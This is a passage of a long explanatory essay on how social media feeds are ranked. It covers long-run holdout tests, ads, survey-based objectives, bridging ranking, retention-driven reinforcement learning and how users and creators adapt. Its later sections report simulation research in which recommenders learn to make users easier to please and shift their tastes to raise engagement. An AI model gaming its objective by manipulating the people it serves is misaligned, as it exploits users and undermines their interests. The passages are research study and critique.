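Outside researchers have found some related evidence. In December 2017, Facebook demoted "engagement bait", posts that urge people to vote, like or share. In *Algorithms and Online News*, Chiou and Tucker (2025) used browsing data from a large American panel to compare Facebook with Twitter, which made no such change. Logoffs from Facebook fell relative to those from Twitter, which they interpret as a sign of a better experience. They found no such fall after Facebook began promoting posts from friends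 and family the following month.

This comparison is weaker than a holdout because Facebook did not assign the change at random. Anything else that affected Facebook but not Twitter that winter could have produced the same result. Log-offs are also an ambiguous measure, since people can leave a site without logging off. Fewer log-offs could also mean longer sessions that users later regretted.

### Notifications and advertisements

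Notifications can raise activity quickly by interrupting people. Facebook tested sending some users only a few. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post that quotes the company's data scientists, says that visits fell at first. The team suspected that happier users would eventually come back more often, so it kept the test running for a year. Visits gradually recovered, and by the end people who got fewer notifications were using Facebook more than people who got the usual number.

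The post gives no percentages. The team chose which notifications to keep based on relevance, for example by predicting which ones people would rate five out of five, so better selection may have contributed as well as sending fewer notifications.

Clicks on notifications can be misleading even in the short term. Meta (2022) describes an Instagram model that chose who got a daily digest by predicting who would click on it. The click rate rose, but many of the digests went to very active people who would have seen the same posts anyway, so the clicks overstated how much activity the notifications had added.

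Slow learning is better documented in advertising. Google's researchers found that people who see poor search ads become less willing to click on ads in general ("ads blindness"), while people who see good ones become more willing ("ads sightedness"). Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, attribute these changes to the relevance of the ads people saw earlier and the quality of the pages those ads led to.

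Google acted on these findings in 2011 by changing its search ad auction to account for an ad's long-run effect on users. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. Short tests could have supported showing more ads, because more ads bring in more money until people learn to ignore them.

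The largest of these experiments took place at Pandora, an American music streaming service. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* that Pandora randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine groups for 21 months. The group with the most ads heard more than twice as many as the group with the fewest. Listeners assigned more ads listened less, and the effect was three times as large as a month-long experiment would have suggested.

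A threefold error can reverse a business decision. Suppose extra ads raise revenue per hour of listening by 2%, and a one-month test finds that listening falls by 1%. Total revenue appears to rise by about 1%. But if listening eventually falls by 3%, total revenue drops by about 1%.

How long a test must last depends on what it measures. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later experiment at Pandora in which researchers varied the number of ads for more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect on paid subscriptions settled in less than six months, but the effect on listening took more than a year to settle.

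### Long tests that favour engagement

Long tests also provide strong evidence that engagement ranking keeps people on a platform. Cunningham reports that it typically raises daily active users by 1% to 9% in the long term, and time spent by 10% to 99%, compared with chronological feeds. In 2018, Facebook gave some users a mostly chronological feed. Their time on the site had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the company wrote up the results. In the 2020 trial by Guess and colleagues, chronological feeds reduced time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter's long-running chronological group also saw far fewer posts than other users.

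A short test would understate the value of engagement ranking here, whereas in the clickbait cases it overstated how much engagement benefited the company.

However, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of predicted engagement. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the ranked feeds included all the platform's other ranking terms, so people may have stayed partly because of the penalties on clickbait. The "chronological" feeds usually kept some quality filters too. The results show that people use a well-tuned ranked feed more than a simple one, but not that the feed with the most predicted engagement would be best for retention.

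Facebook also ran long comparisons for its 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions", the change that its researchers linked to toxic reshares. It surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a six-month holdout group. In another holdout test, the new ranking raised the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. These results count against the idea that the change made users noticeably unhappier. But a holdout test would miss harm that reached both groups, as could happen if publishers wrote angrier posts because of the new ranking.

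Advertising does not always drive people away, either. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 1,810 American Facebook users installed a browser extension on their computers. For one group, the extension hid nearly all ads, reducing the share of ads in what they saw by 82%. Over six weeks, this group's active time rose by only 6% relative to a control group, or about 40 seconds a day, which was not statistically significant. The estimate was almost the same over nineteen weeks. Analyses that gave less weight to the heaviest users found a clearer long-run increase of about 1.6 minutes a day, which is still small for such a large cut in advertising.

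Facebook's own holdout, which had been running for nine years, gave a similar result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that users who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than users who didn't. Both groups valued the service about equally. The median user with ads would give it up for a month for $31.04, and the median user without ads for $31.95, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sahni and Zhang in which users of one search engine reported higher satisfaction when they saw more ads.

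Pandora's listeners may have reacted more strongly because an audio ad interrupts the music, whereas people can scroll past an ad on Facebook. The relevance of the ads matters too. For another group in the 2026 trial, the extension replaced each ad with one that Facebook had chosen for somebody else. After six weeks this had no clear effect on how much they used the site, but over nineteen weeks their active time was 13% (1.7 minutes a day) lower than a control group's.

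Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think people gradually revised their opinion of Facebook as they kept seeing irrelevant ads. Nearly half of the participants had dropped out by the end, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, although dropout rates were similar across groups. Still, a six-week test would have given roughly the right answer about the number of ads but the wrong one about their relevance, and no single test length would have been reliable for both.

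### How much the public cases can prove

Companies run far more experiments than they describe, and the ones that become public are not a random sample. Nobody has much reason to write about a test in which an early gain lasted. Companies have good reason to publicize tests in which they put users first and were rewarded for it, and journalists and whistleblowers have good reason to publicize those in which a company ignored a harm.

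The cases show that reversals happen, but not how often. Cunningham writes that many ranking changes move engagement and retention in the same direction and have similar short- and long-run effects. If that is typical, a two-week test is usually a reasonable guide, and its errors are concentrated in certain kinds of material.

Cunningham compares ranking by engagement to selling apples by their looks alone, which would fill the shops with beautiful apples that have no taste. Clickbait's early engagement gains seem to fade or reverse because people find out afterwards that the headline misled them, and eventually they click less or leave. Notifications and irrelevant ads have a similar effect, since they take up people's attention and offer little of value.

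Hostile posts may not disappoint people in this way. Someone who opens a thread to watch an opponent get insulted usually gets what the post promised. None of the public holdouts separates the effects of hostility from those of clickbait or nuisance. YouTube's "tabloid-style" videos probably come closest, but that label could cover celebrity gossip as easily as alarming news.

There is little public evidence for Cunningham's view that demoting hostile posts, unlike demoting clickbait, often reduces use of a platform. The only study he cites for it is an early version of the experiment that hid toxic posts, and he doubts its estimates. Many people assume the opposite, that rudeness drives people away. Cunningham points out that Google's Jigsaw unit assumes this when it defines a toxic comment partly as one "likely to make people leave a discussion".

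Both beliefs could persist for a long time, because Cunningham puts the typical effect of sensitive material on retention at around 0.1% or less. By the rule of thumb above, a company would need about 16 million users in each group to detect an effect of that size. The largest platforms could run such a test by demoting hostile posts for a random group for a year or more, without changing how they handle clickbait, notifications and advertisements.

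## Objectives built for long-term satisfaction

If people regret the time they spend on hostile or alarming posts, and some leave as a result, a company that wants to keep its users for the long term has a reason to show fewer of those posts. On this view, a feed exploits its users because its objective is crude, and learning from them does no harm if the system uses the right signals.

Platform companies seem to have reason to want long-term satisfaction. According to Cunningham, their leaders would generally give up a lot of engagement for more daily active users, and would accept fewer users now if they were confident of having more later. The platform veterans writing in Lawfare likewise argue that a company that wants its platform to last must care whether people enjoy it. But a ranking system has to score every post, and long-term satisfaction doesn't provide those scores.

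The 2024 workshop is the best public source on how companies approximate that number. Cunningham and colleagues discussed 20 draft propositions with its 18 participants and concluded that adding quality scores and survey answers to predicted engagement can keep more users than using predicted engagement alone. They considered the most promising near-term changes to be better measures of quality and wider use of surveys about single items.

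### Quality terms

The score behind a quality term may come from paid raters, a classifier trained on their labels, or a fixed rule. LinkedIn, for example, predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". Facebook has used how much traffic a website gets from outside Facebook, on the theory that a site popular only on Facebook is probably manipulating the feed.

Such terms can detect problems that engagement metrics miss. In 2019, Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages for African American, Christian and Native American audiences. They mainly copied material that had already drawn high engagement. An originality score can help a ranking system distinguish such copies from originals, which it can't do from predicted clicks alone.

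Workshop participants generally believed that many quality terms raise long-term retention, and the Facebook holdout with fewer of these terms supports this belief. But a quality score that is the same for every viewer misses content that harms only some of them. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be fine for most people but bad for someone with an eating disorder. They cite a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it, rather than the average across all users.

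### Surveys about single items

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used surveys about individual items in ranking, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls the practice "far from pervasive" across the wider industry. Because platforms choose survey recipients at random, the answers don't come mostly from the small group of users who produce most of the likes and comments.

The main problem is that survey answers are scarce. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, shows its satisfaction survey on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those surveys get a click (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). That is less than one answer for every 10,000 views.

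Platforms therefore train a model on the answers they have and use it to predict everyone else's. One company at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. At that correlation, a video whose prediction is two standard deviations above average gets answers only about 0.4 standard deviations above average. A weak prediction can still improve a feed when the system applies it to every ranking decision, but it can't reliably identify which videos a given person will regret.

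Kuaishou asks viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?", and lets them answer "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". Li and colleagues give these answers their own small set of parameters in the ranking model, so that the much larger volume of clicks and watch time doesn't outweigh them. They then train the main model to match the part trained on the survey. In live tests, this improved the platform's satisfaction metrics.

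However, the survey appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so people who leave in disgust after two seconds never see it. Li and colleagues validate the answers by showing that satisfied viewers also engage more, but a survey is most valuable where answers and behaviour disagree. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) added a correction for bias in satisfaction labels to the same survey-based model and found further gains in retention, watch time and likes, which suggests that the original labels were still distorted.

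Facebook asks viewers of its short videos, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a small extra model that takes the main model's predictions as inputs and estimates the answer. Its output raises or lowers a video's final score. Of the videos it labels as matching a viewer's interests, 63.2% do, compared with 48.3% under the earlier rules. In a test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta says that retention also improved but gives no figure.

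A third question is meant to measure retention more directly. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), also at Meta, asked people how likely they were to return to the platform to view more posts like the one they had just seen. They tested whether answers to this question, and to each of two older ones, helped predict who would come back the next day. Each survey had about 59,000 to 76,000 responses from 18 countries.

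| Survey answer added to the behavioural data | Correct predictions of next-day return |
| --- | --- |
| None | 78.0% |
| "How likely or unlikely are you to return…?" | 83.0% |
| "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% |
| "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 78.2% |

The ranking formula gives a video a bonus if the predicted chance of a "likely" answer is above 0.76. It applies a penalty if the chance is below 0.38, and the penalty grows as the chance falls. It makes no change between those values. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large. Clicks on "not interested" fell by 2.6% and reports of content fell by about 1.4%. Bakhshi and colleagues caution that two weeks is too short to establish long-run value.

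The last row of the table is surprising because Facebook now uses that question for its short videos. The two results can both be right. One answer about one video may do little to predict whether someone returns the next day, while a whole feed of better-matched videos brings people back. But the question that best predicts return is also the least like a question about welfare. Someone who can't resist celebrity gossip could truthfully answer "very likely" while wishing it weren't true.

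### Surveys about the whole experience

Companies also ask people how satisfied they are with the platform in general. Each answer covers hundreds of posts, so a ranking model can't easily learn from it which posts to show less. Companies instead use the answers to judge changes they have already made.

Even for that purpose, overall satisfaction is usually not a sensitive enough measure. Workshop participants agreed that most ranking changes don't move it enough to detect, and one Facebook document called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Effects on well-being or polarization are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. By the rule of thumb from the section on holdouts, detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,400 answers in each group, and detecting one of 0.01 takes 160,000. If 2% of people respond, getting 160,000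 answers means asking eight million users per group.

Smaller services have even less chance of measuring long-term satisfaction. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes POPROX, a news recommender for researchers. Very few of its users answered the weekly surveys, even though the team had kept them short. The developers also found almost no published research on how long a change takes to affect users' experience, or how long the effect lasts.

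Narrower questions work better. Instagram found in 2020 that recent changes had made the bullying users reported less severe but not less common. Hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general well-being.

### Predicted dislikes

Facebook's work on dislikes is the most direct evidence that a system can learn from users' reactions to show less inflammatory material. People rarely use negative buttons, and in 2022 Facebook counted about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones. But it trained a model on low-effort actions, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post, to predict which posts each person would dislike, and used those predictions to rank posts.

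"Viral inflammatory content" fell by 8% to 10%. People's ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and their ratings of whether posts led to useful political discussion rose by 4.3%. Cunningham and colleagues don't report the effect on retention, so it is unclear whether the change was worthwhile for the platform.

On most platforms, only a few percent of users use the controls that provide this signal, although one company increased participation as much as tenfold by making them more prominent. Organized groups can also abuse the controls to bury posts they oppose. Some platforms limit how much these signals count, or consider giving less weight to users with a record of abuse.

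### Approval from opposing groups

Another approach is to reward posts that people on different sides approve of, known as bridging-based ranking. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) gives a simple version of the rule:

bridging score = lowest approval rate in any political group

Suppose that two groups of equal size have rated two posts (the numbers are invented):

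| Post | Approval in group A | Approval in group B | Average | Bridging score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joke about group B | 90% | 6% | 48% | 6% |
| Guide to voting by mail | 44% | 40% | 42% | 40% |

A system that counts approvals ranks the joke first, whereas the bridging rule ranks the guide first. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) explains that designers can define the groups in advance or let an algorithm find them in the ratings. The best-known example of bridging is Community Notes on X, which publishes a user's correction to a post only if people on both sides of the political spectrum rate it as helpful. Sparkable, a small non-profit network, similarly favours posts rated highly by users who previously disagreed.

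Facebook found in 2020 that comments with engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that appealed to one side. The evidence from whole feeds is weaker. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, the Diverse Approval ranker did not significantly reduce polarization on its own, and people whose feeds used it spent significantly less time on X. The ranker relied on ratings estimated by a language model, so a system that used people's actual ratings might do better.

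Bridging penalises posts that divide people, but threatening posts don't always divide them. A false rumour about contaminated tap water could frighten both groups and win their approval. An accurate report of discrimination against a minority could score badly because the majority would rather not read it.

### Return visits as the reward

A platform can also skip the surveys and train its system on whether people come back. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and learns which sequences of them earn the most reward. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, describes a 2023 system by Cai and colleagues that tries to minimize

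*T*₁ + *γT*₂ + *γ*²*T*₃ + …

where each *T* is the time until the user's next visit and *γ*, a number below 1, gives later gaps less weight. The weakness is that a user may see hundreds of items before a visit ends, and the return says nothing about which of them deserves the credit. Cai and colleagues acknowledged that the relationship between retention and the feedback along the way was unclear.

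*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes rewarding Kuaishou's system for the long-run value of relationships between viewers and creators. In late 2024, a test on 20% of users raised weekly retention by 0.021%, which the paper describes as highly significant on a platform of that size. The same method had earlier raised revenue from the live-streaming feed on Kwai by 38.64%. In the Kwai test, "lifelong value" meant value to the company, so a long time horizon doesn't by itself make an objective better for users.

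Proxies for retention can also increase time spent per user without bringing in more people. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test on Pinterest with about 12 million users in each group. The new ranking favoured images that people would save and later revisit. Time spent per user rose by 0.39%, but the number of people spending time there rose by only 0.01%, which was not statistically significant.

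A short test can mislead even when it measures departures correctly. In one of Ma's examples, a new algorithm makes recommendations slightly worse for well-served users and much better for badly served ones. In the first period, average quality rises and the share of users who leave falls from 14.1% to 13.6%. But the well-served users who leave would have stayed much longer than the badly served users the change retains. By Ma's formulas, the platform eventually has 3.5% fewer users than before.

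### Separating lasting value from momentary pull

The two-selves model showed why session length can't distinguish value from pull. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose that the timing of return visits can. "System 2" is psychologists' name for slow, deliberate thinking. They assume that a session's pull brings people back soon or not at all, while its usefulness keeps bringing them back for longer. The rate at which a user visits is

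visit rate = *μ* + sum over past sessions of (*a*₁*β*₁e^(−*β*₁*s*) + *a*₂*β*₂e^(−*β*₂*s*))

Here *μ* is the user's basic visit rate, *s* is the time since the session, *a*₁ is the session's pull and *a*₂ is its utility. The effect of pull fades at rate *β*₁ and the effect of utility at the slower rate *β*₂, which are set to 4 and 1 in the simulations. If pull and utility are both 0.25, pull at first adds four times as much to the visit rate as utility does (1.0 against 0.25). One unit of time later, it adds only a fifth as much (0.018 against 0.092). The system estimates each user's two sets of tastes from this pattern and then ranks items by utility alone.

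Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, enough data will separate pull from utility. In simulations, ranking by estimated utility gave users the highest utility possible, while ranking by engagement gave them about half as much when pull and utility conflicted even slightly.

The method was tested only on synthetic data, and a real platform would struggle to meet its conditions. One experiment used about a million sessions from a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need 280 years to produce that many, so a company would have to pool data from people with similar tastes. The proof also assumes that what users see doesn't depend on when they visited before, whereas real recommenders constantly update on users' histories. The method also can't separate pull from utility if both fade at the same speed.

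That last condition is a particular problem for threatening material. A person who anxiously checks for news of a war every day for months produces the slow, steady pattern that the model counts as utility. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly exclude long-term addictive use. They also warn that a company could raise daily active users through impulse alone, if sessions are so absorbing that people keep coming back.

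### Does a long-run objective protect users?

Facebook's dislike model shows that a system can learn from users without exploiting them, which supports the counterargument. The argument about retention is less convincing, because people can keep using a service that serves them badly.

In the two-selves model, a user visits whenever expected utility is above zero, so retention is the same at a utility of 5 as at a utility of 1. A company that maximizes retention therefore has a reason to avoid only the regret that makes people leave. Users also tolerate more overuse when their alternatives are worse. In the earlier example, the user quit once the average session overran by more than five items. If the best alternative use of that time lost a fifth of its value, the same user would tolerate an overrun of almost nine items.

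Researchers at Netflix (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimate in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* that replacing the company's recommender with a list of popular titles would cut engagement by 12%. They treat engagement and variety of viewing as proxies for retention, and therefore for value to the firm. They avoid precise claims about value to users, because retention can rise for different reasons, with different implications for welfare.

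This objection partly applies to a chronological feed. People can return to one out of habit or because their friends are there, so returning wouldn't prove that it serves them well. But no one is adjusting the order of its posts to strengthen the habit.

Surveys avoid some of these problems, but the company has to choose the question. Workshop participants had often found that asking whether a post made the user angry gave significantly different results from asking whether it would make people angry. "Worth your time" is such a low bar that most answers are 4 or 5 out of 5, and YouTube has offered options up to "absolutely outstanding" to spread the answers out. A company can also search for an innocuous question that justifies a decision it has already made. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation.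 This objection does not apply to a chronological feed, which does not use survey answers.

People favour their own side, as they did in Milli and colleagues' feed based on stated preferences. A chronological feed reflects a similar bias because it consists of accounts that the user chose to follow. Of these methods, only bridging directly counteracts this bias.

The most serious gap in these objectives is that they don't measure harm to other people. Someone who enjoys and shares a false rumour about a local minority may never regret it, and will report being satisfied. In Meta's test on short videos, violations of the platform's rules fell by only 0.34%, far less than low ratings did. If Cunningham is right that a platform often loses users when it demotes abuse and extreme politics, a company that cared only about retention would demote them less.

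A chronological feed doesn't account for harm to others either, unless the company adds a filter. In the 2020 trial by Guess and colleagues, switching to chronological order raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, probably in part because it removed quality terms that had ranked those sources lower.

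## How users and creators adapt

Users adapt to their feeds. They stop clicking on the kinds of headlines that have disappointed them, mute accounts that annoy them, like or ignore posts on purpose to train the algorithm, or leave. If enough users did this quickly, hostile and alarming posts would get less engagement and ranking systems would stop favouring them.

But adaptation can also make the problem worse. A system that plans ahead may get more engagement by changing what users like, and creators learn what ranks well and produce more of it.

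### Tiring of a kind of post

Habituation is the weakening of a response after repeated exposure. In a feed, it would reduce the extra engagement that negative posts get, but it might only limit how many appear, without eliminating them. In an invented example, an alarming post has a 5% chance of a click and a calm one 4%, and each alarming post a user sees makes the next one a tenth less appealing until the following morning. The day's first three alarming posts have chances of 5%, 4.5% and 4.05%, so they all beat the calm post, but the fourth, at 3.6%, does not. A ranker that predicted these clicks perfectly would show the user three alarming posts every day.

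Learning from disappointment can last longer. A reader who has clicked on dozens of headlines that promised a secret and delivered nothing may stop clicking on them for good, much as people learn to ignore poor search ads. The closest public evidence is Facebook's test of a feed with fewer quality terms, where an early gain in activity later reversed. If disappointment explains the reversal, readers took more than a month to turn against clickbait, and possibly much longer. Disappointment would do little to turn readers away from hostile posts, because those posts usually deliver what they promise.

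### Acting with the algorithm in mind

Some users change their behaviour to control what they will see later. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) call this strategization in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. In their model, a naive user does whatever is best at the moment, while a strategic user also considers how the algorithm will respond. Suppose watching a car crash video is worth 1 to a user now, but the user expects it to bring four more crash videos, each worth −0.5. A naive user watches it, but a strategic user scrolls past because the total would be 1 − 4 × 0.5 = −1. If everyone were strategic, the logs would contain little evidence of morbid curiosity.

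To test whether people behave like this, the researchers built a music player and recruited 750 participants. They told half of them to expect personal recommendations at the end. After a warm-up session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no information. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so any difference in behaviour came from what people believed.

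Participants who thought likes and dislikes mattered used them on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered. Participants who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, and skipped 3 more songs within the first five seconds, so people were willing to give up some listening to teach the algorithm.

Participants had less success adjusting their listening time. Those who were told about it seemed to vary it more from song to song, as a strategic user would, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Critics of engagement ranking worry more about attention signals such as dwell time than about likes, which are easier to control.

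Cen and colleagues also asked participants whether they tried to influence algorithms in daily life. ChatGPT classified about 47% of the written answers as clear cases of doing so, though that share varied widely over ten runs and the sample did not represent the general population. One person gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted more punk. Others used private browsing to keep a passing interest out of their records, and one clicked away quickly from unwanted posts so that a pause would not count as interest.

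The researchers expected younger people to be more strategic but found no consistent difference between participants above and below 35. *Confident kids, cautious elders* (Chung, 2026) similarly reports that young people are more confident in their understanding of algorithms but not more knowledgeable about them.

The experiment is good evidence that people can act strategically, but choosing songs is a calm task. Someone who has just read an infuriating post is less likely to think about how replying will affect next week's feed. In Shirali's model, refusing a tempting item was worthwhile only for users who looked several steps ahead.

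Strategic behaviour can also mislead a company. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) shows mathematically that it can help a company at first, by supplying hints that the company would otherwise miss. But behaviour recorded under one algorithm then predicts behaviour under another poorly. For example, a user may avoid celebrity gossip only because the current algorithm overreacts to every click. A company planning a gentler algorithm would wrongly conclude from its logs that this user dislikes gossip.

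A company might respond by relying on signals that users don't know about. If people choose their likes to influence what they are shown, it can measure how fast they scroll, until they learn about that and adjust their scrolling too. Each such change would make the ranking depend more on involuntary reactions, which are the most likely to reflect shock or morbid curiosity. The paper recommends making strategic behaviour unnecessary instead, for example by offering users several algorithms and better ways to give feedback.

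### Controls and defaults

Platforms already offer controls such as "see less like this", muted words and chronological feeds, but usually only a few percent of people use them. Research on Twitter in 2022, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the ranked feed.

Defaults make a large difference. When Meta let users choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did so. When it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Although the setting has nothing to do with ranking, these figures suggest that low use of a control is a poor measure of how many people would accept what it offers. The other 65% turned the counts back on, which shows that people can find a setting when they care enough. However, internal documents from 2022 reported that young users found it overwhelming to change their notification settings.

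Surveys also show a gap between what people say they prefer and what they choose. Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. The heaviest users prefer algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. They also produce more of the data a ranker learns from, so the people happiest with the ranking have the most influence on it.

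Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, reports that Australia's government has moved to make chronological feeds the default. If people respond as they did to hidden like counts, this would change far more feeds than an optional setting would. For people who want to adjust their feeds themselves, DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, introduce MySky, a Bluesky feed whose users can inspect and change how it ranks posts. MySky gives users much more control than a mute button, but it still requires them to adjust settings, which people are reluctant to do.

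### Organised engagement

Users can also act together. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately engaged with or avoided posts to influence other people's feeds. Readers on TikTok, for instance, have organised to promote books by marginalised authors.

Their model explains why this can work. A recommender that has explored too few combinations of users and items detects only the strongest patterns of taste. Suppose 100 mainstream readers each rate a popular book 1, and 16 others each rate a niche book 1. Each pattern's strength (its singular value) is the square root of the number of readers in that group, so the strengths are 10 and 4. If the recommender can't detect patterns weaker than 5, it will recommend the popular book to everyone.

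If 20 of the mainstream readers also rate the niche book 0.5, the weaker pattern rises only to about 4.4 and the recommender still misses it. A rating of 0.9 raises the pattern to about 5.3, and the niche readers get the book they want. If the rating is above 1, the recommender will start sending the niche book to those mainstream readers too.

The researchers simulated such a campaign with data from the book site Goodreads. Recommendations improved for the niche readers, and overall accuracy barely changed. But the campaign included 80% of the readers who mainly liked the most popular books, far more than most real campaigns could recruit.

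Fedorova and colleagues also found that a successful campaign benefits a platform that seeks engagement, because participants interact more than they otherwise would. Such a campaign can lift posts that would otherwise rank low, but it gives the company no reason to change its objective. It is also poorly suited to countering hostile posts, since replying to one in protest may promote it. Users would have to organise to ignore such posts, which is harder to coordinate, and the effect is harder to see.

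### Who stays when others leave

Leaving seems to be a user's strongest response, since a user who has left produces no engagement. In the two-selves model, a company that kept increasing the pull of its content suddenly lost the user. But in a large population, departures can make a system's data more misleading.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that an outlet publishing inflammatory material may attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. A recommender judged on its performance with the remaining users can then appear to have improved.

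In a hypothetical group of 100 users, half click on 10% of hostile posts and 4% of calm ones, and the other half click on 2% of hostile posts and 6% of calm ones. On average, users click on 6% of hostile posts and 5% of calm ones. If half of the second group leaves in disgust, the averages become 7.3% and 4.7%. The advantage of hostile posts grows from 1 percentage point to 2.7, although nobody's tastes have changed.

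Personalisation reduces this danger, because a system with data on each user's habits can show calm posts to the second group before they leave. A company that tracks daily active users would also notice the loss, but it might not learn the cause, since the people who could have explained it no longer appear in the data.

### Making users easier to please

A system judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve by making better predictions or by making users more predictable. Krueger and colleagues studied when a learning program will discover the second method even though its designers intended only the first.

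In the simplest test, a program guesses two random numbers in each round. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But a guess above 0.5 for the second number removes all the randomness from the first number in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, guessing zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Always guessing zero for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second raises the second number's error from 1 to about 1.25 but reduces the first number's error to zero, so the total falls to about 1.25.

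Ordinary training did not find this trick, because it adjusts each guess to reduce the error in the current round. Population-based training often did, even though the measure of success was the same. This method runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A copy that happens to guess above 0.5 makes its later rounds easier, so it scores well and is copied.

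The researchers then simulated a news recommender. With population-based training, it predicted clicks more accurately and changed users' interests faster and further. The researchers had designed the simulation so that showing people a topic always increased their interest in it, so selection only made the change larger, and only among programs with more than 60% accuracy. Moving the programs between separate groups of users, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, fixed the problem in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

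Companies do something similar when they test several versions of a feed and keep the one with the most engagement. A version that made users easier to please during the test would tend to win, even if it did no planning. Tastes have more time to change in a year-long test than in a two-week one, so the long tests that help a company detect regret could also reward a system for changing its users.

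*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses simulated users to compare a short-sighted recommender, which maximizes engagement at each step, with a long-sighted one, which uses reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over the whole interaction. The simulated users gradually adopted tastes that the recommender seemed likely to satisfy. Users with some tastes also chose less randomly, which let the recommender get more engagement from them.

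The table gives three scores for the items that users chose, based on the users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-sighted, also rewarded for the other two scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

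The long-sighted recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but from items that were worthless by users' original standards. The recommender in the last row largely avoided this problem. Carroll and colleagues describe its loss of engagement as slight, but it got 30% less engagement than the ordinary long-sighted recommender and 8% less than the short-sighted one, so a company that cared only about engagement would not choose it.

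Some changes in taste are harmless, such as coming to love jazz or chess because somebody recommended it. The comparison with random recommendations allows for some natural change, but a random feed only roughly approximates life without a recommender.

These results come entirely from simulation. The researchers chose a setting in which the long-sighted system would act on its incentive, and wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much such manipulation occurs in practice. The trial that switched on X's ranked feed for some users changed their opinions and whom they followed, but it provides no evidence that the algorithm favoured those changes because they made users easier to engage.

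It is also unclear how many platforms plan ahead in this way. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes reinforcement learning for recommendations as largely experimental. However, Carroll and colleagues cite work led by YouTube and Meta that improved real systems, and Kuaishou has tested such methods on a large share of its users.

Neither simulation involved fear or anger. A long-sighted system would make people angrier only if angry people were easier to predict or engaged more. That is plausible for committed partisans, who react reliably to their opponents, but a devoted fan of a football club or a knitting channel may be just as predictable.

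### What creators learn

People who post can see which posts succeed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of Twitter in which each additional word combining moral judgement with emotion was associated with a 12% increase in a message's likelihood of being shared. If the effect compounds, three such words correspond to an increase of about 40%. Another study they cite found that Facebook and Twitter users shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about their own. These are correlations, but creators who want an audience can copy successful posts without knowing what caused their success.

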